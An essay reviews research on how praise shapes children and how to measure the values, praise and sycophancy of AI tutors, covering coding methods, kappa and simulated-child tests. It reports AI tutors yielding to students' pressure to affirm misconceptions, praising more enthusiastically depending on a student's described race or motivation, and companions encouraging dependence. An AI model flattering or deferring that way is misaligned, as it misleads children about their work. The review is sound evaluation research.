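In *The specificity of parenting effects*, Gunderson, Donnellan and colleagues (2018) examined praise and criticism separately. They analysed surveys in which 317 pupils in first to eighth grade and 282 in fifth and eighth grade reported how their parents praised and criticised them. In the second survey, process praise was the only kind of feedback that predicted a wish to learn for its own sake, and person criticism was the only kind that predicted a weaker belief that intelligence can grow. Person praise predicted neither.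 Children's own reports are useful because they record the message the children perceived, and Grusec and Goodnow treat perceiving the message as the first step in taking on a value. However, a discouraged child may remember more criticism than she received.

Children's beliefs about intelligence are of interest partly because they might affect how well children do at school. In *Parent praise to toddlers predicts fourth grade academic achievement*, Gunderson, Sorhagen and colleagues (2018) returned to 53 of the children they had recorded as toddlers and looked at their maths and reading comprehension. Early process praise predicted better results seven years later through the children's belief that intelligence can grow. However, *Peer Feedback Reflects the Mindset and Academic Motivation of Learners* notes that Gunderson's team found no direct relation between the praise and the results.

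Both statements can be true. Suppose praise correlates at 0.3 with the belief, and the belief correlates at 0.3 with test results. The route through the belief then produces a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 between praise and results, and a researcher would need nearly a thousand children to detect that reliably. With 53 children, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant. Child & Family Blog calls the study a strong case for praising toddlers' effort, but a sample of 53 children is too small to make a strong case.

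Parents who praise effort also differ from other parents in ways that the recordings can't separate from praise. They may offer harder puzzles or stay calmer when a child fails, and they pass on genes that affect how the child does at school. This objection is even more serious for AI than for advice to parents, because an AI tutor that copied these parents' phrases would copy nothing else about them. It would benefit children only if the phrases themselves had caused the benefit.

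Researchers have also tried to teach pupils directly that ability can be developed, a belief called growth mindset. In these trials, pupils usually take a short course about how the brain learns, and researchers compare their later grades with those of pupils who took a different course. The average gain has been about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. If a course devoted to the belief raises grades so little, praise that only hints at it may not raise them much either.

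Supporters of these courses reply that struggling pupils gain more than the average suggests, and that an hour or two of lessons is tiny compared with years of feedback from adults. The second point is fair, but it is a reason to run longer trials, not evidence of a larger effect. There is also some doubt about how much the belief shapes what children want. In *The specificity of parenting effects*, Gunderson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found a correlation of 0.19 between the belief and the wish to learn. They found no significant relation between the two among their own pupils.

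Praise could still affect how children see themselves even if it has little effect on their grades. A girl can keep her marks up while becoming convinced that one bad exam would prove her stupid.

### Inflated praise and low self-esteem

Adults gave twice as much inflated praise to children with low self-esteem as to those with high self-esteem in research by Eddie Brummelman and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Being Called “Incredibly Good” Is Bad for Children*. In another of their studies, 114 parents gave their child 12 timed maths exercises at home with no researcher in the room, and the researchers counted the praise from video recordings. Brummelman (2016), in *Well-Meant Praise Can Discourage Children*, explains that adults who inflate their praise are trying to raise the self-esteem of children with low self-esteem, and that they also give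 these children more person praise.

Researchers count praise as inflated if it contains words like "very", "amazing" or "incredibly". They don't check it against the work, so their results measure only how strong the wording is. One of the most common examples from the maths exercises was "You answered very fast!", which may have been true. By the same rule, every child in Mueller and Dweck's experiments heard inflated praise before the remark about being smart or working hard.

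One theory is that inflated praise lowers children's self-esteem by setting a standard they can't keep meeting. Another is that children believe the praise and become narcissistic, with a grand view of themselves that needs constant admiration. Brummelman's team tested both theories by observing 120 Dutch parents with their children, aged 7 to 11, and following the children over time. In *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), more inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem. It also predicted more narcissism, but only among children whose self-esteem was high to begin with.

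Together, these findings suggest a vicious circle. A boy doubts himself, so his mother tells him his drawing is incredible. He feels the next one has to be incredible too, doubts himself more, and gets even stronger praise. But the same pattern could appear even if the praise had no effect. A mother may notice her son losing confidence before it shows up on a questionnaire, and praise him more in response. The extra praise would then come before a measured fall in self-esteem that it did not cause.

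An experiment avoids this problem by assigning praise at random. Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022), in *Parental praise and children's exploration*, ran one at a Dutch science museum with 202 children aged 8 to 12. Each child wore a virtual-reality headset and tried 60 times to copy a line in the air without seeing their own stroke. The line turned green for success and red for failure. The computer judged each attempt against the child's own recent ones, so every child failed fairly often, 36 times on average. Halfway through, a parent said through the headphones "You did well!", "You did *incredibly* well!" or nothing about the performance. The researchers measured how much the children varied their movements after a failure, which they took as a sign of exploring new ways to succeed.

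Compared with no praise, modest praise led to more exploration among children whose self-esteem was more than 0.93 standard deviations below average, and to less among those more than 1.07 above it. If self-esteem followed a bell curve, those groups would contain about 18% and 14% of children, so modest praise would have made no detectable difference for roughly two-thirds. Inflated praise had no detectable effect on anyone. The researchers had predicted the benefit at low self-esteem but not the harm at high self-esteem. However, they note that the same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment on children's willingness to take on harder tasks, in which a professional painter praised their drawings.

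The paper suggests that "you did well" reassures a child who expected to do badly, but may sound lukewarm to one who expected to do very well. Perceived sincerity does not seem to explain the result, since it was unrelated to how much the children explored. The paper also says that modest praise seemed more sincere to children than no praise, but it reports a lower average for modest praise (2.89) than for no praise (3.23) on a scale from 0 to 4.

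The experiment shows only that one dose of inflated praise failed to help children, not that such praise harms them. The effects of modest praise were small, and varying an arm movement is very different from choosing a hard maths problem. Even so, the result is evidence against the common idea that the least confident children need the strongest praise.

Person praise may be riskier for children with low self-esteem. Parenting Science's *Praise and intelligence* describes an experiment in which children who lost a competitive game felt much more shame if they had earlier received person praise, but not if they had received process praise or none. The increase was largest among those with low self-esteem.

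Children can also learn something from praise that the adult didn't mean to tell them. In *You did incredibly well!*, teachers gave more inflated praise to pupils from poorer families than to equally successful pupils from richer ones, apparently because they attributed the poorer pupils' success to effort. In a second study, 63 children aged 10 to 13 read about two pupils who had each got seven questions out of ten right but received different praise from their teacher. They tended to think the pupil who received inflated praise was more hardworking and less smart. Children can draw this conclusion only by comparing praise, so it may matter less when a child uses an AI tutor alone, though it could still matter if friends compare what the tutor told them.

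### What adults correct, let pass and make approval depend on

Adults show children their standards through what they correct and ignore, as well as through what they praise. A teacher who marks every misspelling but ignores a paragraph copied from the internet suggests to the class that spelling matters more than doing their own work, which is probably not what she intended. The girl's maths tutor praises everything but corrects only wrong answers. If she picks up a standard from the tutor, the most likely one is that answers have to be right, however she arrived at them.

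There is more research on correction than on what adults let pass, which is hard to study because an observer has to notice when an adult could have corrected a child but didn't. The surveys by Gunderson and colleagues suggest that criticism of a child affects her beliefs about intelligence more than praise does. Gunderson and colleagues also describe an experiment in which five- and six-year-olds heard criticism either of themselves, such as "I'm very disappointed in you", or of what they had done. The children who were criticized personally gave up sooner and felt worse. Every group heard some criticism, so the experiment can't show whether criticism of the work helped children or just did less harm.

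Approval can also depend on meeting a standard. A father may be delighted by a good school report and disappointed by a bad one, yet be equally affectionate either way. If he becomes distant after the bad one, his affection depends on the result, which psychologists call conditional regard. Studies generally link conditional regard to a feeling of inner pressure and to self-worth that rises and falls with success. This is close to introjection, the stage at which a child keeps to a standard out of shame.

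Much of this evidence comes from asking young people how their parents treated them and how they feel about themselves. A teenager who feels worthless may remember her parents as colder than they were, and parents may become colder because a child is already unhappy or difficult. Conditional regard could plausibly make children feel worse about themselves, but these studies can't show how large that effect is.

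Mueller and Dweck's experiments suggest that self-worth can come to depend on results even when nobody withdraws affection. The children who lied about their scores had heard only praise until the hard puzzles, and no one had threatened to think less of them. An AI could create the same dependence by attributing good answers to the child's cleverness. A cartoon tutor that looked hurt whenever a child got something wrong or missed a day would imitate conditional regard more directly. A tutor can avoid this by being as friendly after a wrong answer as after a right one, without praising the wrong answer.

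### Which findings are firm enough to guide an AI

A developer has to choose some way of responding to children's work, so weak evidence can still be useful if acting on it has few drawbacks. The case against telling children that a good result shows how clever they are rests on large effects in early experiments, which later studies have only partly reproduced. Still, children who were told only that they had done very well coped better with failure than those who were also told they must be smart. Leaving out the remark about being smart might make some children slightly less confident while they are succeeding. That seems acceptable, though the evidence does not justify treating an occasional "you're good at this" as dangerous.

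The evidence against inflated praise is less direct, because the link with falling self-esteem comes from observation and the virtual-reality experiment found neither harm nor benefit. But inflated praise gives a child false information about her work, so a developer has good reason to make praise match the work even if the effect on self-esteem turns out to be small. Having the AI praise a child more strongly whenever she sounds unsure of herself would be a mistake, since adults already do this and nothing here suggests that it helps.

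Replacing every "you're clever" with "you worked hard" has much weaker support. The experiments give conflicting estimates of how much process praise helps, and adolescents may take it as an insult. It can also be false. A tutor that tells a child she worked hard on a problem she solved in four seconds is inflating its praise in a different way. A remark about something the child visibly did, such as checking a step or changing her method, at least avoids that error, although few of these experiments tested remarks that specific.

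Adjusting praise to a child's self-esteem is not yet justified. The evidence that modest praise has opposite effects depending on self-esteem comes from brief experiments in which the children first filled in a questionnaire about themselves. An AI would have to guess a child's self-esteem from her messages, and if it mistook a confident child for an anxious one, its reassurance could make her less willing to explore.

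It is unclear how often an AI should praise a child. Brummelman and colleagues tested only a single remark, and they ask whether children who hear praise constantly become used to it or more sensitive to it. If children become used to it, the 9,600 compliments from the girl's tutor may have affected her little more than the first few hundred did. But if they become more sensitive, even very small effects from each compliment could add up to a large one by the time she is ten.

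## Measuring what the AI says and how much of it a child hears

The girl's maths tutor is invented, so its 9,600 compliments could be calculated with one multiplication. For a real product, researchers have to examine the replies, decide which values they express and what kind of praise they contain, and then estimate how much of this a particular child heard.

Researchers can summarise the values in an AI's replies with a value profile, a table of how often and how strongly the replies express each value on a fixed list. The tutor's profile might show that 62 of every 100 replies expressed achievement, with an average strength of 2.1 out of 3, and that only 4 expressed concern for other people.

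### Schwartz's ten values

Many researchers use a list of ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Schwartz treated values as goals that motivate people. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same ten values appear across cultures. The remarks in the last column are invented.

| Value | What matters to someone who holds it | A tutor's remark that would express it |
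|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | "How would you like to tackle this?" |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | "Let's try something completely new." |
| Hedonism | Enjoyment | "Skip it if it isn't fun." |
| Achievement | Success that others recognise | "You're top of the leaderboard!" |
| Power | Status and control | "Learn this and you'll be the boss one day." |
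| Security | Safety and stability | "Stick with the method you know." |
| Conformity | Obeying rules and not upsetting others | "Do it the way your teacher told you." |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | "Your grandparents learnt it this way too." |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to you | "Could you help your brother with this one?" |
| Universalism | The welfare of everyone, and of nature | "How could we share it fairly between all of them?" |

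Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and power, tend to conflict. Honesty falls under benevolence and obedience under conformity, but persistence has no category of its own, so a researcher who suspects that a tutor teaches children to give up would have to add one.

### Giving the model a questionnaire

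The simplest way to build a profile is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes forty people in a sentence or two each, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) gives an example portrait that begins "It is important to her to be rich." A respondent's score for a value is the average of their ratings for that value's portraits.

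In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 models in September 2026 on a much larger set of questions, 242 from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public opinion. They marked each question as counting for, counting against or having no bearing on each of Schwartz's values. For example, if a question asks whether children should learn obedience at home, and "yes" counts for conformity and against self-direction, a model that says yes with a probability of 70% gains 0.7 on conformity and loses 0.7 on self-direction. A model's score for each value is the total across all the questions.

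They also asked every question in 625 settings, which varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. That makes about 150,000 questions per model. The settings changed scores most for power, stimulation and hedonism, and hardly changed them for universalism and benevolence.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the models with about 95,000 people who had taken the survey. Twelve leading commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were on average 0.98 units from the human average, compared with a typical distance of 0.53 among people. Nine of the twelve were closest to a type that makes up about a tenth of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of those nine came from OpenAI, so they are not nine independent cases.

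The method is thorough, but it reveals little about a particular product. Many of the survey's questions concern religion and politics, which a maths tutor may never mention. A company also gives its tutor written instructions that the underlying model lacks. Han and colleagues found that a model uses partly different mechanisms to express values by default and to express them when instructed. Profiling the underlying model therefore cannot replace testing the tutor as children use it.

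### Making the model choose

A dilemma forces a respondent to choose between two values, whereas a rating scale lets them rate every value highly. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 5,728 two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o labelled the value behind each option, and two of the researchers checked 800 labels and accepted 92%. The team sorted the labels into four groups: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

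GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked an option in each dilemma. For each pair of values, the researchers calculated how often a model chose one over the other, then averaged the results into a "winning rate" for each value. If a model chose growth over connection in 70% of the relevant dilemmas, over security in 55% and over achievement in 60%, the winning rate for growth would be (70 + 55 + 60) / 3, or about 62%. In results published in February 2026, all three models favoured growth over connection.

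The dilemmas came from forums about careers, friendship and adult relationships, so nobody has shown whether a child who asks whether to practise the piano or go to a friend's party would get advice with the same slant. A developer could write dilemmas from children's lives, and wouldn't need thousands. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) calculates that 107 choices are enough to estimate how often one person picks each of Schwartz's values.

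The order of the options can distort the results. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two options, 92.5% of the choices stayed the same, but *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 92% of the time. In *GYROval*'s own tests of twenty models, changes such as giving a model a different role or topic moved scores by more than a fifth of the scale, yet the models stayed in much the same order. A developer can therefore be more confident in ranking a tutor's old and new versions by how much they favour achievement than in measuring how strongly either one favours it.

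### Why the answers may not match behaviour

A tutor's replies to a child's questions may reflect different values from its answers to a questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two match in eight open models. Two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The researchers then took 104 real requests, such as appeals for advice, and five possible replies to each. Earlier research had linked many of these replies to particular values by asking 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking.

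The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply and built a second profile from those probabilities. This second profile correlated with the two questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28.

One reason may be that it is obvious what questionnaire items measure. The portrait of the woman who wants to be rich is plainly about wealth, so a model trained to give socially approved answers can give it a low rating. A request for advice about a job offer doesn't show which value is being measured. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models answered less consistently.

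Some of the mismatch may also be noise. The models did not assign similar probabilities to replies linked to the same value. They may have no stable tendency for that value, or the method may measure it badly. But people's questionnaire scores predicted which of these replies they identified with, so the replies carry some information about values.

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave open models the same 5,144 situations in three formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own. In the 17 model set-ups with complete results, the ranking of values from the ratings correlated at 0.73 with the ranking from the choices, but at only 0.43 with the ranking from the written responses. In one situation, GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest, but a different response won every head-to-head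 comparison, and the model's own response was mostly about safety and legal options.

Scoring free text is unreliable. One automatic scorer found at least one value in 53% of the written responses and another in 97%, and their leading values matched less than a third of the time. *Value Portrait* (2025) warns that human annotators also bring their own biases and stereotypes. The low correlations therefore don't prove that models behave differently from how they answer questionnaires, but they are a good reason not to judge a tutor by its questionnaire answers.

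### Coding values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), all at Anthropic, studied real conversations instead of test questions. They sampled 700,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies called for judgment and not just facts. A Claude model then listed the values that each conversation showed, and no person read the conversations in the main sample. For example, if someone complained about their job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

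The model produced 3,307 different labels, which the researchers grouped into a hierarchy. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time. This test is easier to pass than one where people label conversations without seeing the model's labels, because a reviewer may accept any label that sounds reasonable.

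The method captures what users receive, but it would miss most of what the girl hears. A conversation about fractions is mainly factual, so the first filter would probably discard it, along with any standards the tutor conveyed through praise and correction. A researcher studying tutors would have to keep those conversations.

Huang and colleagues also found that Claude often repeated the values people expressed, such as authenticity. A child who talks a lot about winning may therefore hear more about winning than the product's average profile suggests.

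### Coding praise

Praise is easier to code than values because it is usually explicit. Coders split each reply into units, usually sentences, and label each one. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise for the person, the process and the outcome, and also scores how strong the praise is. Here is an invented reply from the girl's tutor, with strength scored from 0 to 4.

| Sentence | Label | Strength |
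|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant answer!" | Outcome | 4 |
| "You checked step two and caught the slip." | Process | 1 |
| "You're a natural." | Person | 3 |
| "Now try question five." | Not praise | 0 |

None of these labels shows whether the praise is inflated. Researchers who study parents usually judge this by the wording. A tutor's logs also contain the child's work, so coders can score it separately and check whether the praise is stronger than the work deserves.

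Two coders should label some of the same replies without consulting each other. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because they will agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025), two people checked 50 transcripts of human tutors for praise and agreed on 96% of them. If each found praise in about 44% of the transcripts, they would agree by chance on 0.44 × 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.56, or about 51%. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.92.

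The same 96% agreement would be much less impressive for a rare label. If each coder marked 3% of sentences as person praise, they would agree by chance on 94% of sentences, and kappa would be only about 0.3. A developer should ask for the kappa of each label, especially person praise, which may be rare.

Language models can do much of this labelling. In *Sycophantic Praise*, published in June 2026, people sorting sentences into the three kinds of praise or none reached a kappa of 0.62 with one another, and a language model reached 0.69 against their labels. The model was worse at judging strength, with a kappa of 0.62 compared with 0.75 between people. (That kappa is weighted, meaning that near misses count as partial agreement.)

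Judging the quality of praise is harder than detecting it. Thomas and colleagues report that five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, detected praise with 94–98% accuracy and scored 83–89% on judging its quality. But a model also got full marks for quality when it and the human rater both found no praise, as happened in more than half of the transcripts. Based on these figures, the models seem to have agreed with the human rater about quality in only 50–60% of the transcripts that contained praise.

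The verdicts were also debatable. The coding rules classed "great work" as praise for effort and "great job" as praise for the outcome, a distinction few children would notice.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result. The best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, correctly judged the effectiveness of 88% of responses that tutors had written to praise an imaginary student. A model that called every response effective would have scored 72%, so the improvement is real but moderate. Newer models probably do better, but no labeller can be more reliable than the human labels used to check it.

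### Does the praise carry information?

A tutor can praise often and still be informative if better work gets stronger praise. To check this, a researcher takes 200 of the tutor's replies and has teachers mark the child's work from 0 (no sensible attempt) to 4 (correct and well explained) without seeing what the tutor said. Coders then score the strongest praise in each reply from 0 to 4. In this invented example, each column averages 40 replies, and the second tutor is made by a rival company.

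| Quality of work | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl's tutor: average praise | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Rival tutor: average praise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

On a graph with quality along the bottom and praise up the side, the straight line that best fits each tutor's replies is:

- Girl's tutor: praise = 3.0 + 0.1 × quality
- Rival tutor: praise = 0.4 + 0.7 × quality

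The slope, the number that multiplies quality, is how much stronger the praise gets when the work improves by one mark. The girl's tutor has a slope of 0.1, so going from the worst work to the best adds only 0.4 to the praise, and she can learn almost nothing about her maths from the praise. With the rival tutor, the same improvement adds 2.8. The other number, the intercept, is the praise a child gets for work that deserves none. This baseline flattery is 3.0 for the girl's tutor and 0.4 for its rival.

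The slope is an average, so the researcher should also look at how widely the replies scatter around the line. If they scatter widely, a child can learn little from a single compliment, even when the slope is steep. The sample also needs some very poor work, because otherwise the researcher has to extrapolate the intercept from replies to better work.

Careless marking makes a tutor look more flattering than it is. If random error accounted for 30% of the variation in the teachers' marks, the rival tutor's slope would be about 0.5 instead of 0.7, and its intercept about 0.8 instead of 0.4. Averaging two teachers' marks for each piece of work reduces the problem.

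### What researchers have found in AI systems

I know of no published slope for a children's tutor, but *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) contains a hint of one.

One paper describes AI feedback on statistics exams in November 2025. Students who answered correctly got more praise than those who earned partial marks or none, so the slope of praise against marks was above zero. Some incomplete answers still received a "Good work", so the intercept was also above zero.

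Other researchers have measured sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces a test for AI tutors called EduFrameTrap. A simulated student states a misconception in one of six subjects, such as maths or biology, and the tutor responds. The student then presses the tutor to agree, and the researchers score only the tutor's next reply. In results published in May 2026, GPT-5.2 gave in in 14.2% of dialogues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 14.0%, but the two models gave in to different kinds of pressure.

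| How the student pressed the tutor | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon that didn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Said that notes or a teacher supported the mistake | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to say they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

An anxious child is probably more likely than a confident one to plead not to be wrong. If so, two tutors with the same overall score could treat her quite differently.

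The choice of judge also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 14.1% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 replies on which the two judges disagreed and found 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 of them sycophantic. If the judges missed sycophancy at that rate in all the replies they both passed, the overall figure would be about 23% instead of 14%, although 98 replies are too few for a precise estimate. Both figures describe tutors under deliberate pressure, and ordinary lessons should produce less sycophancy.

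Praise can also depend on how the child has been described to the AI. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on the same 600 essays by eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14), changing only a sentence describing the student. Students described as unmotivated got more enthusiastic phrases such as "I love this example!", while those described as motivated got more precise criticism. Comments for students described as Black used words such as "powerful" and "excellent" more often and contained less about evidence and grammar than comments for students described as white.

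Tan and colleagues measured the shift by finding the 20 words most typical of the comments for each group and counting how often they appeared. Describing a student as unmotivated raised the share of that group's typical words from 5.8% to about 10%. The lists include neutral words such as "why" and "specific", so the figure does not show how much praise increased. A name that merely suggested a student's race or gender had a smaller and less consistent effect. The models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, were old when the paper appeared in March 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. But the test is easy to repeat, and it matters for any tutor that stores a description of each child.

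The largest set of figures comes from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own product. It covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, spoke frankly and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

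The grader was itself a Claude model, and EduFrameTrap shows why that could matter. The figures count whole conversations, so they are not comparable with EduFrameTrap's rates for single replies, and they come from Claude's general users, so they may not apply to children. Still, they show that a single average can hide large differences between topics. A child who uses a chatbot for spelling and another who asks about a quarrel with a friend could encounter very different amounts of flattery.

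New versions can change these rates quickly, so a measurement from one version of a tutor may be wrong for the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, in a test that replayed conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic.

### From minutes of use to remarks heard

Parents and app timers usually report use in minutes, but a quiet tutor and a gushing one can fill the same twenty minutes. To estimate exposure to praise, a researcher multiplies four numbers:

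remarks heard = minutes of use × replies per minute × praise remarks per reply × share of replies the child takes in

Suppose the girl has four 20-minute sessions a week for forty weeks, or 3,200 minutes a year. Suppose also that the tutor replies once a minute, coders find an average of 1.3 praise remarks per reply, and she takes in three-quarters of the replies. She then takes in 3,200 × 1 × 1.3 × 0.75 = 3,120 praise remarks a year. If 80% of them concern the outcome, 15% the process and 5% the person, that is about 2,500 remarks about her answers, 470 about what she did and 160 about what she is like.

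Small errors in the four numbers multiply too. If each true value could be up to 20% above or below its estimate, the yearly total could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 6,500. That range is too wide to tell a heavily praised child from a lightly praised one, so it is worth replacing as many of the estimates as possible with records.

### Exposure logs and their gaps

An exposure log is a record of what an AI said to a particular child and when. It should include the model version, whether the reply was spoken or written, and whether the child stopped the audio or moved on early. The log replaces the first three estimates with counts. It is less useful for the fourth, because a reply can play in full while the child isn't paying attention. Researchers could watch a small group of children using the product and use what they see to estimate how much other children take in.

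Keeping the tutor's replies is better than keeping only a count of its compliments, because researchers who later suspect that its treatment of mistakes matters more than its praise can code the replies again. But years of a child's conversations are highly sensitive. The tool that Huang and colleagues used protects privacy partly by discarding details that appear in only one or a few conversations, which works for a profile of the product but not for a record of one child. As a compromise, the child's own device could label the replies and send researchers only weekly totals, although researchers could not then recode the replies.

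Shared devices are a more ordinary problem. If the girl's brother uses her account for a third of the sessions, she hears only 2,000 of the 3,000 remarks in the log. The app could ask who is using it at the start of each session, and researchers could compare some of the answers with a family diary. Children may also use a parent's account, and the log then records them as adults or omits them.

A log also covers only one company's product. The girl might use the maths tutor for 80 minutes a week and a general chatbot for five hours, and the tutor's developer would see only the 80 minutes. Researchers can ask families to share records from other products, but the families who agree may differ from those who don't. Researchers should at least ask which other products the child uses and how often, because a child who rarely uses one tutor may hear plenty of similar praise from another product.

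Some of what the AI says reaches children outside the app. A mother may read the tutor's weekly report aloud, or a friend may repeat what a chatbot said about a drawing. People also weigh an AI's words against what others tell them. In Anthropic's sample, 22% mentioned seeking support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals, but transcripts include only what users happen to mention.

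If these errors are random, they usually make a real link between praise and later changes in children look weaker than it is. Errors that differ between groups of children are a more serious problem. Suppose anxious children mute the tutor more often than others. A log that didn't record muting would overstate their exposure, and a researcher could then mistake their existing anxiety for an effect of praise they never heard.

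## Testing an AI on simulated children

Collecting three years of a child's conversation logs takes three years, so a developer who needs results sooner may have a second AI play the child. The two systems can complete a month of daily conversations in hours, and if the tutor turns out to flatter excessively, no real child has been exposed to it. The developer can also test two versions of the tutor on the same simulated child, which is impossible with a real one.

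The simulated student in EduFrameTrap pressed the tutor only once. If an AI's conduct changes gradually, for example because it remembers that a child likes compliments, a much longer test is needed to reveal it.

### A simulated month, one day at a time

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, built such a test and published it in June. They call it Theater-Stage-Judge, after the parts that write the scenes, play the user and score the AI. Suppose the user is a five-year-old girl, and the AI is playing Bobo, a companion for young children. Each simulated day has five steps:

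1. A scriptwriting model drafts three possible scenes. Some are everyday events, and others give the AI an opportunity to do something risky.
2. The system picks one scene, partly by how well it suits the girl's state of mind and partly by chance.
3. A model turns her psychological state, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for things such as separation anxiety, into a stream of first-person thoughts.
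4. An actor model reads those thoughts and three memories from earlier days, then talks to Bobo as the girl for up to seven turns. Bobo receives the memories too.
5. A "director" model reads the conversation and changes each number by at most 0.2. If her separation anxiety was 0.5, it will be between 0.3 and 0.7 the next day.

The judge, GPT-4.1, then scores Bobo's conduct from 0 to 4 on one kind of risk, such as encouraging a child to think that a machine is alive. If the girl asks whether Bobo feels pain, Bobo would score 0 for claiming to be hurt and close to death, 2 for calling the answer a secret, and 4 for explaining kindly that it has no body and can't feel pain. When a day scores 0 or 1, the judge also looks for replies on earlier days that led up to it and takes a point off those days' scores.

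Three experts scored 100 of the conversations without seeing the judge's scores. Their consensus agreed well with the judge, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. But the sample was chosen to include every score from 0 to 4, and agreement was best at the extremes. Agreement is probably lower on typical days, when the judge often has to choose between a 3 and a 4.

The full test covered six models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3.1-pro and DeepSeek-V3. It examined 24 risk dimensions, six for each of four age groups between 3 and 29. Each dimension had three personas, with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability. Each model spent a simulated 30-day month with each persona, for a total of 6 × 24 × 3 = 432 months, or 12,960 days.

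### Which risks scored worst

The models did worst on "cognitive trust", which includes whether a child learns to treat the AI as an authority. They averaged about 2.64 out of 4 on it and 2.78 on emotional dependence, the next lowest. Values, social skills and physical safety all averaged between 3.13 and 3.16. The dimension most relevant to the girl's maths tutor is "scaffolding capability" at ages 7 to 13, which roughly measures whether the AI's help leaves the child able to work alone. It averaged 2.47, one of the lowest scores.

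Scores were lowest for users aged 19 to 29 (2.64) and 3 to 6 (2.91), while both groups in between averaged 3.17. Shen and colleagues attribute this to what people struggle with at each age. But GPT-4o played the users in the youngest and oldest groups, and two other models played those in between, so the low scores might come from how GPT-4o plays a user. The risks and the products also differed by age, so the comparison can't show which age group is most at risk.

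Each age group has one values dimension. For the youngest it is "normative reinforcement", roughly whether the AI supports the rules of behaviour that young children are learning. Shen and colleagues list it among the dimensions that the models handled relatively well, yet they also report that performance on it held up to the end in only 3 of 18 simulated months (17%). For "stereotype neutralization", the values dimension for young adults, the figure was 33%. The 17% figure depends on an unusual way of measuring decline, so it may be less alarming than it looks.

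### Retention falls even if the AI never changes

Shen and colleagues argue that risk accumulates as a user's relationship with an AI goes on, so short tests make the AI look safer than it is. Their main evidence is retention, the share of simulated months in which the average score up to a given day is at least as high as the score on day 1. Retention starts at 100% by definition. By day 30 it had fallen to between 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 55.6% for GPT-4o.

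To test the measure, imagine an AI that never changes. Each day, regardless of what happened before, it scores 4 with probability *p* and 3 otherwise. If a month starts with a 3, which has probability 1 − *p*, it always counts as retained, because the average can't fall below 3. If it starts with a 4, it counts only while every later day is also a 4, because a single 3 pulls the average below 4 for good. The probability of scoring 4 on all of the first *t* days is *p*^*t*, so:

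retention on day *t* = (1 − *p*) + *p*^*t*

With *p* = 0.9, this gives:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score that day | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Retention | 100% | 91% | 58% | 33% | 14% |
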